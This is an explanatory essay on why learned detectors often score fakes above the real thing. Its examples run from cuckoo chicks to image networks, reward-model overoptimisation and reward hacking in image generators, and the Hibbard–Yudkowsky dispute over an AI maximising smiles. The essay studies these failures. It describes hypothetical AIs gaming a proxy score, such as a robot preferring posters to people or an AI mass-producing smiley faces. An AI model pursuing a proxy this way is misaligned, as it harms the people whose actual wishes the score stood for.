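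Chicks can also adapt within their own lifetime. Young Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos, for example, adjust their begging to what brings food. The results in other species are less consistent. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* found that cuckoos raised by brown babblers, their main host in the region, sounded like their hosts, while those raised by blackcap babblers mostly didn't. Either the chicks can't imitate blackcap babblers or blackcap babblers don't care whether the chicks sound like them.

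Adult cuckoos can also get around host defences. Grey bushchats often abandon a nest if a cuckoo lays early in the bushchats' laying period, but not if it lays late. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nest desertion as an anti-parasitism strategy in hosts* that this is why cuckoos lay late in bushchat nests, even though they lose some of their usual head start in hatching. A cuckoo that arrives too late to lay can destroy the brood so that the hosts nest again. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Farming Behavior by the Large Hawk‐Cuckoo*, filmed a large hawk-cuckoo removing a week-old chick in south-western China.

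### Learning from the wrong example

Hosts that accept a parasite show another way a learned detector can fail, though acceptance isn't evidence that they prefer it. *How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring* (2020) distinguishes perceptual error, where an animal can't tell two things apart, from template error, where it compares them with the wrong model. Sharper senses reduce perceptual error but can make template error worse. If a warbler had learned to recognize a cuckoo chick as its own, better eyesight would make it reject its real chicks more reliably.

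Suppose the household robot learns what its family looks like from its first week of camera images. If the family is away that week and there is a poster in the hall, the robot learns the poster instead. When the family comes home, it gives them low scores because they don't look like the poster. If the family had been at home too, the robot would have learned both and treated the poster as another member of the household, which is a much less serious mistake. The makers could avoid either mistake by checking the first week's images or retraining the detector later.

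## Do artificial detectors score fakes above real people?

A researcher with access to the inner workings of an image-recognition network trained on photographs can search directly for the image it scores highest. Tinbergen and Perdeck could not do this with gull chicks, so they had to guess which models a chick might like.

### Searching for the highest score

Researchers call this search activation maximisation, or feature visualisation. As Evans sets it out, the aim is to find

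$$x^* = \arg\max_x D(x)$$

where $x$ is the list of an image's pixel values, $D$ is the detector's score, and $x^*$ is the image that scores highest. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, software works out the gradient of the score, which shows for every pixel whether a little more brightness would raise or lower the score, and by how much. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps:

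$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla_x D(x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, $\nabla_x D$ is the gradient, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. This search changes the image and keeps the network fixed, whereas training uses much the same arithmetic to change the network's connections. The search can get stuck on a minor peak, so researchers often run it several times from different starting points.

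If the household robot's smile detector used the log-likelihood ratio from the earlier example, the gradient would be 1 everywhere, so the search would keep raising the corners of the mouth until they reached the edge of the picture.

Changes that a person would barely notice can also raise a detector's score if they are spread across the whole image. A colour image 256 pixels square contains 196,608 brightness values, three for each pixel. Suppose that these values run from 0 to 1, and that a crude detector multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Repainting a mouth that covers 2,000 values, and changing each by half the brightness range, adds at most 10 to the score. Changing every value in the image by only 0.01, in whichever direction raises the score, adds 19.7. Real detectors are much more complicated, but searches for images that score highly on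 them often turn up similar fine textures, which researchers call adversarial patterns.

So a fake could outscore every real face without exaggerating any recognisable facial feature. The household robot, for example, might prefer a poster that looks like static to one of a face with an enormous grin.

Researchers often restrict the search to keep such textures out, for example by penalising fine detail. Evans shows that the images can then look surprisingly like real things. A network trained to resist adversarial patterns produced recognisable dogs, birds and insects, although its training had only required it to tell animals apart. In principle, it could have done that without any record of what a whole animal looks like, since stripes alone distinguish a zebra from a horse. Images for single units in the middle of a network tend to be simpler, such as a mass of pointed dog snouts.

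The results also depend on what the network had to distinguish during training, as the favourite colours of Hanson's pigeons did. A related technique called Deep Dream boosts a whole layer of a network at once. It fills pictures with dogs if the network learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs that includes 120 breeds of dog. If the network learned from photographs of places, Deep Dream adds arches and windows instead.

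Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, evolved images to excite single units in CaffeNet, an image-recognition network, and compared them with photographs. Their method, which needs no gradient, scores a batch of images, keeps the best, and mixes and mutates them to make the next batch. They tried it on 100 units from each of four layers. Most of the evolved images excited their unit more than any of over 1.4 million photographs did, including the network's own training set. For a unit that detects honeycombs, the evolved image scored about 1.4 times as high as the best photograph.

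So most of these units give their highest score to something other than the real thing, which is one of the four conditions for preferring an exaggerated fake. But the units covered many different subjects, and probably few had much to do with people.

### A model's response to faces

The closest test for human faces used TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that takes in video and predicts the fMRI activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of a viewer's brain. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) searched for still images that would maximise the predicted activity of seven brain regions, including the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects.

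The researchers kept the model fixed and ran 3,000 optimisation steps from each of five random starting points. Maximising activity in the face area alone tended to produce images that activated many regions, so they maximised the average activity in the face area minus the average everywhere else. They also added a small penalty on fine texture.

| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
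| Random noise (average of five images) | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The predicted response to the optimised image is 4.2 times the predicted response to the photograph. This ratio depends on the baseline, because zero on the model's scale means average activity rather than no activity. The ratio is 3.6 when the response to noise is used as the baseline.

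The comparison was fair in some respects. Bladon and Bent converted the photograph and the drawing to greyscale and gave all the images the same size and format. The optimised image also lowered the predicted activity of a region that responds to places, so it didn't simply raise predicted activity across the whole brain. But they used only one photograph and one drawing, and compared them with the best result from five searches. Another portrait might have scored well above 0.080. Bladon and Bent present the comparison only as a rough indication of size.

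The highest-scoring image was partly an exaggerated face. All five searches produced shapes resembling eyes, a nose ridge and the outline of a mouth or jaw, though the arrangement varied. However, the highest-scoring image wasn't clearly the most face-like, and for one panel of their published grid Bladon and Bent substituted the clearest face they had. When they let the search use colour, the predicted response was almost the same (0.343), but the image gained a pink and teal tint and a fine texture. They think the texture contained adversarial patterns that raised the score.

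All these responses came from the model. Bladon and Bent did not scan people as they looked at the images, and leave that to future work. The fourfold difference therefore shows how an artificial detector of face-like features behaves, and is only a prediction about the human brain.

### Neurons in living animals

Earlier experiments tested similar predictions on real neurons. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo matched neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, to nodes in an artificial network. They used the network to design images that should excite particular neurons, and showed the images to animals. The neurons were on average about 40% more active for these images than for natural ones, according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*.

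The same experiment gives a reason to be careful with TRIBE v2. The artificial network was nearly 90% accurate at predicting how neurons would respond to natural images, but only about 54% accurate for the synthetic ones. A search produces images far from anything the model was trained on, where its predictions are least reliable. Scans might well show a smaller difference than TRIBE v2 predicts, or none.

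Ponce and colleagues avoided this problem by using the responses of real neurons as the score. A monkey kept its eyes on a point while images flashed for a tenth of a second each, and electrodes recorded a neuron or small group of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of the visual system. Each experiment began with 40 random textures. In every generation, the software kept the ten images that had produced the strongest response and bred 30 new ones. The process ran for up to 250 generations, or until the monkey lost interest. The images came from a generative network that had learned the statistics of natural photographs, so the search was less able to reach high scores with fine static.

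The images produced significantly stronger responses as they evolved in 45 of 46 experiments. The strongest response to an evolved image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a natural one in 24 experiments and significantly lower in one. The difference was not significant in the other 21.

One of the few sites that favoured natural images was in a part of the brain that responds to faces. The images it favoured were photographs of a person who visited the monkeys every day in a protective mask and gown. The images evolved for this site looked a little like that person, but it responded to them slightly less, by 3.7% of its maximum rate. Familiar people may therefore already be close to the best possible stimulus for some neurons.

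*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a method called an inception loop, in which researchers record neurons while a mouse looks at natural images, train a network to predict the responses, and use the network to design images that they show to the same neurons. The 2019 experiment that introduced the method used an unusually good control, the best patch for each neuron from 5,000 new photographs, matched to the designed image in size, position and contrast. In one mouse, 114 of 150 neurons responded more to the designed image, 52 of them significantly, while 11 responded significantly more to the patch. The designed images often looked very much like the best patches, so those that won were only mildly unnatural.

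*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* points out that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little in common, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Recognition depends on many neurons together, so no single neuron in these experiments should be treated as a detector of people. An image that strongly activates one neuron may not look more like a face to the animal. The animals also didn't choose between a synthetic image and a real one.

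### When detectors act as judges

A search that runs for thousands of steps will probably find something odd about any detector. More surprisingly, ordinary AI-generated pictures can also outscore real ones, even though nobody has tuned them to a particular detector.

In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied models that rank pictures by how well they match a written description. For each photograph in two standard collections, they combined its five captions into one, had an image generator produce several pictures from that caption, and kept the picture most similar to the photograph. They then mixed the real and generated pictures and searched them using the original captions.

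The size of the bias varied widely between models. On one of the collections, FLAVA ranked the generated picture first for 61% of captions and the matching photograph first for 9%. A smaller model trained for the purpose ranked the generated picture first for 32% and the photograph first for 26%. BEIT-3 ranked each first for about 39.8%.

Human judges didn't generally find that the generated pictures matched the captions better, even though the pictures were made from them. On the same collection, they found the photograph more relevant in 46% of cases and the generated picture more relevant in 14%, and saw no difference in the rest. The generated pictures' advantage therefore didn't come from visibly exaggerating what the caption described.

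To find the cause, Xu and colleagues retrained one of the models to stop favouring generated pictures and looked at how its internal description of each picture had changed. The changes were much the same from picture to picture, even when the subjects were unrelated. When the team added the reverse of these changes to the original model's descriptions of real photographs, the model ranked the photographs above the generated pictures. This suggests that generated images share a signal, perhaps a little like a watermark, that people can't see but that raises the score the model gives them.

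A household robot with such a detector might prefer an AI-generated face on a screen to the person holding the screen, even if the face had normal proportions. The experiments fed image files directly to the models, so it is unclear whether the signal would remain when a camera films the image on a screen.

The bias can also reinforce itself. Generated material that ranks highly is more likely to end up in the next round of training data, and Xu and colleagues found that a model trained on more AI-generated pictures favoured them more strongly. *Generative Ghost* (2025) reports the same for video, where the bias came partly from how the picture changes over time.

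Similar results exist for text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) recounts how researchers first found that search models favoured passages written by language models over human passages with the same meaning. One proposed explanation is that search models implicitly use perplexity as a sign of relevance. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the words that actually occur probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, then

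$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

A text has a perplexity of 10 if each word had a one in ten chance of appearing, and a perplexity of 2 if each had a one in two chance. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity. If this explanation is right, machine-written text scores higher than human writing because it is more typical. A text full of wild superlatives would presumably score lower, because fewer of its words would be predictable.

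Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models show a similar preference. Given two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a language model, the models tended to pick the machine-written one more often than human judges did. The comparison with humans makes it less likely that the machine-written descriptions were simply better, but it doesn't show whether the models were responding to exaggeration or to familiar phrasing.

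These biases are a problem for anyone who wants an AI to recognise and value people, but they need a different explanation from the gull chick's preference for a red rod. The rod has stronger features than a gull's bill, whereas a generated photograph or paragraph may have quite ordinary features and still score higher than a real photograph or a human-written paragraph.

### Training a generator against the score

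Searching for the highest score produces one image at a time, but training an image generator on the score shifts everything it makes toward features that score highly. Much the same would happen to the posters of a household robot that learned to print its own.

The danger is overoptimisation, which means pushing a proxy score so high that the thing it stood for gets worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge everything would have been too expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained other reward models to imitate its verdicts, and used these as proxies. When they trained a language model on a proxy with reinforcement learning, the score from the stand-in judge followed a simple law:

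$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the improvement in the judge's score. The distance $d$ is how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number $\alpha$ is the gain in the judge's score per unit of distance when $d$ is 1, and $\beta$ is how quickly that gain shrinks as the distance grows. Both have to be estimated from data for each proxy.

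The slope of this curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$. Setting it to zero gives the distance at which the real improvement is greatest:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\,d^*$$

The improvement falls back to zero at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is always about 2.7 times as far as the peak. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, for example:

| Distance $d$ | Improvement in the judge's score |
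|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 7.4 | 7.4 (the peak) |
| 12 | 6.2 |
| 20.1 | 0 |
| 25 | −5.5 |

Anyone watching only the proxy would see it rise the whole time, even though beyond a distance of 20.1 in this example, the model is worse than it was before training.

Image generators show a similar pattern, though recent studies usually plot scores against training steps instead of $d$, so they don't test the formula. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. It adds that stopping training early avoids this collapse but doesn't remove the underlying cause.

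Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards and tracked its progress on other measures. One reward, HPS, came from a preference model, which is trained on people's choices between images to predict which they will like. Training on this reward raised the HPS score and a separate aesthetic score, but the pictures less often contained the things requested in the prompt. Colours became so vivid that the images looked unreal, and shortly after 1,200 steps the measurements began to collapse. Rewards for including the right objects led to plainer scenes with the object in the middle, and aesthetic scores fell.

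The vivid colours are fairly easy to see as exaggeration. People probably like colourful pictures up to a point, and a score trained on their choices may keep rising past that point, much as animals often keep responding more strongly as a stimulus gets more intense.

Other faults seem to go unpenalized rather than rewarded. Training with every reward produced some distorted objects, duplicated limbs or blended figures, including a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one with such faults and one without, and compared the scores the reward models gave them. HPS scored the image without faults higher in 108 pairs and the faulty one higher in 94, which is close to chance. HPS apparently doesn't favor these faults, but if it doesn't penalize them either, training on its scores won't discourage them.

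On a benchmark called WISE, however, the generator trained on HPS scored higher than the original for realism (0.45 compared with 0.36) and much higher for aesthetics. Some optimisation against an imperfect score can evidently help before it does harm, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton's law predicts.

### What later work changed

The law treats distance as the thing that matters, and fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each proxy. Work on image generators suggests that the way a training method uses the scores matters too. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) looks at a popular method in which the generator makes a group of images for each prompt. The method compares each image's score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

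$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The larger $A_i$ is, the harder training pushes the generator toward images like that one. If three images score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the best gets an $A$ of 1.22. If they score 0.301, 0.300 and 0.299, the best still gets 1.22, even though a difference that small is probably meaningless. Once all the images in a group are about equally good, the method keeps pushing just as hard toward images that score slightly higher because of the detector's quirks.

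This fits what happened in training. With a version of HPS as the reward, scores kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160, with badly oversaturated colours. The collapse came much earlier than in Hong and colleagues' experiment, but the two set-ups differ too much for comparing step numbers to be very informative. With another reward model, the pictures drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

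Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment used a stand-in judge whose scores counted as the truth by design. No such judge exists for real preferences, so later studies also had to find a replacement. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) trained a generator on one preference score and held back another, PickScore, as an independent check. Both scores rose together over 150 steps, with no obvious sign of overoptimisation. Longer training could still add objects that nobody asked for or make the style drift.

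A score held back from training gives a warning only if its faults differ from those of the score used in training. If both scores are too high for the same fake, they will rise together and the training will look successful. This could easily happen with faces.

### Prettier faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced a bias toward attractive faces from human raters to the images that generators produce. They asked 47 people to rank faces described as AI-generated, though half the pictures were photographs of real people. When comparing two real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge only image quality. This doesn't quite prove that attractiveness caused the higher ranking, because the same people supplied both the rankings and the attractiveness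 ratings, and a better photograph might have raised both.

The team then used the rankings to simulate a contest like the online leaderboards for image generators. When attractive generated faces competed against less attractive real ones, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on the Elo scale used in chess, equivalent to winning roughly two match-ups in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they finished only 12 points ahead. But the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller in the second contest, so the difference between the results doesn't show that people prefer fakes for reasons other than attractiveness.

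The team then tested five preference models on 100 face pictures, altering one feature at a time, such as the hair colour or the shape of the nose, for 40 features in all. For four of the models, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other feature, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. The fifth, ImageReward, had a correlation of 0.30, and the instructions for its human raters put the least emphasis on personal taste. Two scoring models that hadn't learned from human preferences didn't show the same pattern.

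PickScore, the independent check in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, had a correlation of 0.64. If a generator trained on another of these scores started making everyone more attractive, PickScore would probably rise too.

Mannering and colleagues trained one generator on a version of HPS and another on PickScore, and made 5,000 images with each after every round of training. In both cases, the average attractiveness of the faces tended to rise, and the faces became noticeably younger and more female. A separate model, trained on labelled photographs of celebrities, rated attractiveness from 0 to 1.

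The drift can even override an explicit request, so that pictures score higher while showing roughly the opposite of what the prompt asked for. The team asked several generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted the random noise that each image starts from, over 20 steps, to raise its HPS score. That score is supposed to reflect both how well a picture matches its prompt and how good it looks. With PixArt-α, the HPS score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 and average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87. With SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

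These faces have moved a long way in one direction, but they may still be within the range of real faces. Plenty of celebrities presumably rate 0.87 or more, and because the rating scale stops at 1, it is poorly suited to detecting a face prettier than any real person's. To find out, someone would need to score a large and varied set of real portraits with the same preference model and prompt, then check whether the generator's best faces score higher than all of them.

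## Would a more accurate detector be enough?

If a detector scores a fake higher than any real person, the obvious remedy is a better detector. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over that remedy in 2006, when Yudkowsky was drafting a book chapter on AI risk that criticised Hibbard's proposal to reward powerful machines for signs of human happiness. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If so, a powerful enough AI might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

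### The smiley-face dispute

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. He wrote that even simple networks could learn the difference, and that face recognition systems were already picking out individuals in surveillance video. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a system that recognized faces, voices and body language more accurately than any human.

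Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard by email that June. His main point was that the AI is the code, and there is no separate, sensible AI that receives the code and could return it if it did the wrong thing. For example, the household robot may correctly represent a poster as paper, but its reward comes from the camera model. Unless the makers connect that information to the camera model, it only helps the robot find posters that earn more reward.

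The chapter had also used a story about the US Army, which may be a legend, since Yudkowsky never traced it to a source. Researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks using 100 photographs, and it then classified another 100 perfectly. But in the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. Yudkowsky replied that the problem affects learning from labelled examples in general, and that even a network the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake.

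Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, set out the argument more fully in 2008. Suppose that people label some pictures for an AI, and it later meets things that nobody has labelled:

| Picture | Label | Rule A: a smiling person | Rule B: anything smile-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frowns, cats, a boat and a car | No | No | No |
| A new smile | None | Yes | Yes |
| A molecular smiley face | None | No | Yes |

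Both rules fit every label. An AI that learned Rule B could tell a molecule from a face as well as anyone and still count both as smiles. A more accurate detector wouldn't help, because the correct rule depends on what the people wanted, and the pictures don't show that. Someone sorting paintings, for example, might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint.

Hibbard could have added smiley faces to the examples and labelled them "no", but as with posters and dolls, that would have covered only the fakes people think of. Yudkowsky also pointed out that an AI can't make molecular smiley faces while it is still weak enough for people to correct, so it never gets corrected for making them.

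Hibbard had revised his proposal in 2004 so that the recogniser would keep learning, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognised. The family could then tell the robot that a poster doesn't count. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because the AI could mass-produce things that resembled people agreeing with it. The revision seems to help as long as real people give most of the answers. But if the recogniser ever accepted a talking doll as a person, the doll's agreement would reinforce it too.

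Yudkowsky's last objection applies even to a perfect detector. Suppose the AI learns exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. It can get smiles only by pleasing people while it is weak, but once it is powerful, it can wire somebody's face into a permanent smile and make copies. The makers' mistake was to reward smiles when they cared about something else, and it leads to this outcome even though no fake has fooled the detector.

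### Didn't modern networks learn these categories?

Critics have since argued that later developments in AI weakened the 2008 post's argument. In the post, Yudkowsky compared Hibbard's plan to building a chess program by training a network on winning and losing games, which he presented as a naive hope from the 1950s. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and the engine Stockfish now uses a neural network to judge positions. One critic also asked a language model about molecular smiley faces, and it gave the sensible answer.

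Yudkowsky's defenders have replies to both examples. AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible moves, so its play doesn't depend on the network alone. And a language model trained to give answers that people rate highly would say the right thing about smiley faces whatever it went on to do. But defenders who make the second reply concede quite a lot, because the model must have learned roughly where people draw the line to give the answer they want.

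In 2008, Yudkowsky described the central problem as communication, because no set of training examples could fully convey a category like "good". He supported this by counting the ways to sort images into two groups. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to sort them. Any realistic set of labels fits an enormous number of these sortings. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some rules over others.

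The counting is correct, but it applies equally to modern networks, which usually learn something close to the human category. Their inductive biases must therefore suit everyday concepts better than the number of alternatives would suggest. So the counting argument alone can't show that a learned smile detector will be bad. It is still unclear how the detector would score images unlike any that people have labelled, and a robot seeking a high score has a reason to find such images.

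### Faces with noses

Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component could ruin the result. An AI that valued everything people do except variety might repeat one perfect moment forever. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet modern face generators don't leave out noses. She showed eight generated faces that she hadn't specially selected, and all of them looked normal, though she had once seen a generated face made of neon green goo.

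Grace argued that a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Networks that learn from many examples tend instead to make small errors throughout. People's values already differ somewhat, so an AI whose values were slightly off might be no worse than another person.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wasn't persuaded. He accepted that an AI can work out what a face is, but said that if you ask it for the most facelike thing possible, the result doesn't look very human.

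The discussion that followed showed that "most facelike" could mean two things. Grace's examples came from a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator tries to tell these pictures from photographs. The most facelike picture could be the one the generator makes from the most probable list of numbers, or the one that a discriminator or classifier scores highest.

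The most probable case is easy to produce. The random numbers a generator starts from usually come from a bell curve centred on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. One participant tried this with a face generator and got an ordinary face. Even so, the most probable case need not be typical. A list of 128 such numbers usually has a length (the square root of the sum of their squares) of about 11.3, while a list of zeros has a length of 0. The difference is more obvious in text, where the most probable essay might be a single word, because every further word multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

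Soares meant the second, which is also the one that matters for the household robot, because the robot acts on a score. Bladon and Bent's search for the image that most excited a model of the brain's face area found loose arrangements of eye-like shapes, which supports him to some extent. A face generator can work well without passing such a test, because it is built to produce typical faces. Grace's examples therefore show that a network can learn what faces normally look like, but not that a face detector gives its highest score to a face.

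### Does staying near the typical cost too much?

Grace's defenders replied that nobody gets good pictures by maximising a classifier's score alone. Modern image generators combine a model of what pictures normally look like with a score for how well a picture fits the request. An AI could plan the same way, by looking for actions that are good and fairly normal.

The likelihood-ratio smile detector, which gave a mouth at position $x$ a score of $x + 0.5$, shows how this would work. Suppose that the robot subtracts a penalty for rarity. Among real smiles, $x^2/2$ measures how much rarer a mouth is than the typical one, on a logarithmic scale. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, the robot now maximises

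$$x + 0.5 - \lambda\,\frac{x^2}{2}$$

The highest-scoring mouth is at $x = 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the robot prefers a mouth at $x = 1$, and about one real smile in six exceeds that. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it prefers $x = 5$, the same one-in-3.5-million mouth as before. Any penalty stops the score from rising forever, but only a fairly heavy one keeps the robot's favourite mouth within the range of real smiles.

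The sceptics answered that a heavy penalty makes results more typical but worse. Faces are common in the pictures that generators learn from, so a good face is also a typical one and the penalty does little harm. They predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces, then guided by a face classifier, would struggle to produce anything but nightmarish faces. An AI restricted in this way couldn't do much that people hadn't done before, and the sceptics thought that most good futures would look strange to us now. The other side replied that a planning system could retrain on its own results and gradually learn to do new things, much as people plan unfamiliar futures.

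The sceptics' objection is weaker for a robot that only needs to enjoy its family's company, because nobody needs it to discover a new kind of smile. But the penalty has another drawback, because it applies to unusual people as well as unusual objects. Someone whose face has been badly burned may have a smile that is far from typical. A robot that avoided exaggerated posters in this way might also prefer other family members to that person.

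The two cases also differ in how easily people can catch mistakes. Almost anyone can see that a green face is wrong, but people are much worse at judging whether a complicated plan will turn out well. A single bad plan could also do serious harm, while one bad picture in a million does none.

### Training a detector to resist small changes

These arguments would matter less if people also recognised a detector's highest-scoring examples as good ones. Ordinary accuracy does little to ensure this. A search for high scores follows the detector's gradient. As *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts, Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its accuracy stays the same.

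Suppose a classifier computes a raw score for every category, then turns these into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Adding the same large bonus for brightness to every raw score changes no probability, so the classifier is exactly as accurate as before. But a search for the highest raw "smile" score will now produce a white picture. The bonus has no effect on a robot rewarded for the probability, but it would affect one rewarded for the raw score.

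Adversarial training tries to make a classifier more reliable by training it on images altered to fool it. For each training image $x$ with the correct label $y$, software looks for the small change $\delta$ that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the network to reduce that error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

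Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $\theta$ is its adjustable connections, and $L$ measures its error. $\epsilon$ is the most that any brightness value may change, often 4 or 8 steps on a scale of 255. Changing an image along such a classifier's gradient tends to add features that people also associate with the category, so researchers have used these classifiers to guide image generators.

How far does the improvement go? Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images that a network assigns to a category with more than 90% confidence. They sampled them by searching from random noise until the network's confidence passed that level. Then they estimated how many independent directions the images varied in, using the participation ratio:

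$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation in one direction. Three directions with equal variation give 3, while variations of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

The small photographs in the study each contain 3,072 brightness values, but real photographs of a category such as cats vary in only about 10 effective directions. One standard network classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, yet the images it confidently put in a category varied in about 3,060 directions, so it accepted a vast range of pictures that no person would. It classified none of the test images correctly when an attacker could change each brightness value by up to 8 steps.

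Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better also accepted a narrower range of images, but even the most resistant had about 250 effective directions. Most of the sampled images looked like noise. A network that withstood attacks on 43% of test images produced nothing recognisable, while one that withstood attacks on 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, all from categories where it accepted an unusually narrow range.

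These fakes often score higher than real images. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about real photographs they classify correctly, so a synthetic image that passes 90% beats most of them. The same happened with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Real photographs usually score about 0.3 for a vague phrase such as "an image of a cat", and noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues found images that also looked like noise but scored at least 0.6 for similar phrases.

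The method may make these results look a little worse than they are. Each search began with noise and stopped as soon as it reached the required score, so it was likely to find noisy images. A search that started from a photograph or continued for longer might find more natural ones. But the existence of noisy images that reach the required score is still a problem for a robot that follows the score.

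### When robust detectors disagree

If people can't recognise an image, it is hard to know how they would want a detector to classify it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore searched for images that people could still classify. They compared four of the best adversarially trained classifiers in pairs. For each pair, they looked for an image that the two networks confidently classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car.

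The pictures came from an image generator called BigGAN, and the search adjusted the generator's list of 128 random input numbers and the mix of the two categories. The search needed no gradient, and neither did the one that Ponce and colleagues ran on monkey neurons. The team also kept the list's length as a vector to at most 11.5, just above average, so that the generator stayed near its usual inputs. This is a version of the restriction that Grace's defenders had in mind, though mixing two categories isn't typical.

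The search produced 1,008 images. Sixty people chose between the two categories, with ten judging each image. The four networks agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks did no better than chance.

The design partly guarantees the figure of about 50%. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so whenever a person agrees with one, the other is wrong, and the average for all four has to be 50%. But the design didn't guarantee that every network would score near that average. If one network's boundaries had matched people's, it could have scored over 85% while the others did worse. None scored that high, so each of these networks can be pushed into confident mistakes that people don't share.

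Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the images, give a better measure of how far such networks differ from people. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the networks more resistant to attacks didn't tend to agree with participants more. The four original networks agreed with participants more often on images aimed at other networks (64.6–72.0% of the time) than on images aimed at themselves. A detector can therefore agree with people reasonably well until someone searches for its particular mistakes, as a robot rewarded by that detector would.

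Reznik and colleagues explain that robustness stops helping because adversarial training directly guides a network's behaviour only close to natural images. A poster with an enormous grin changes the pixels around the mouth by far more than 4 steps in 255, so the training may have no effect on its score. They suggest classifiers that also learn what each category normally looks like. These matched human judgements better in earlier work on small, simple images, but nobody has yet tested them this way on detailed photographs.

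The experiment's eight categories were two vehicles, a ship, a plane and four kinds of animal, so it didn't test human faces. A detector trained on a huge variety of faces might do better, or its mistakes might just be harder to find.

### What a good test result covers

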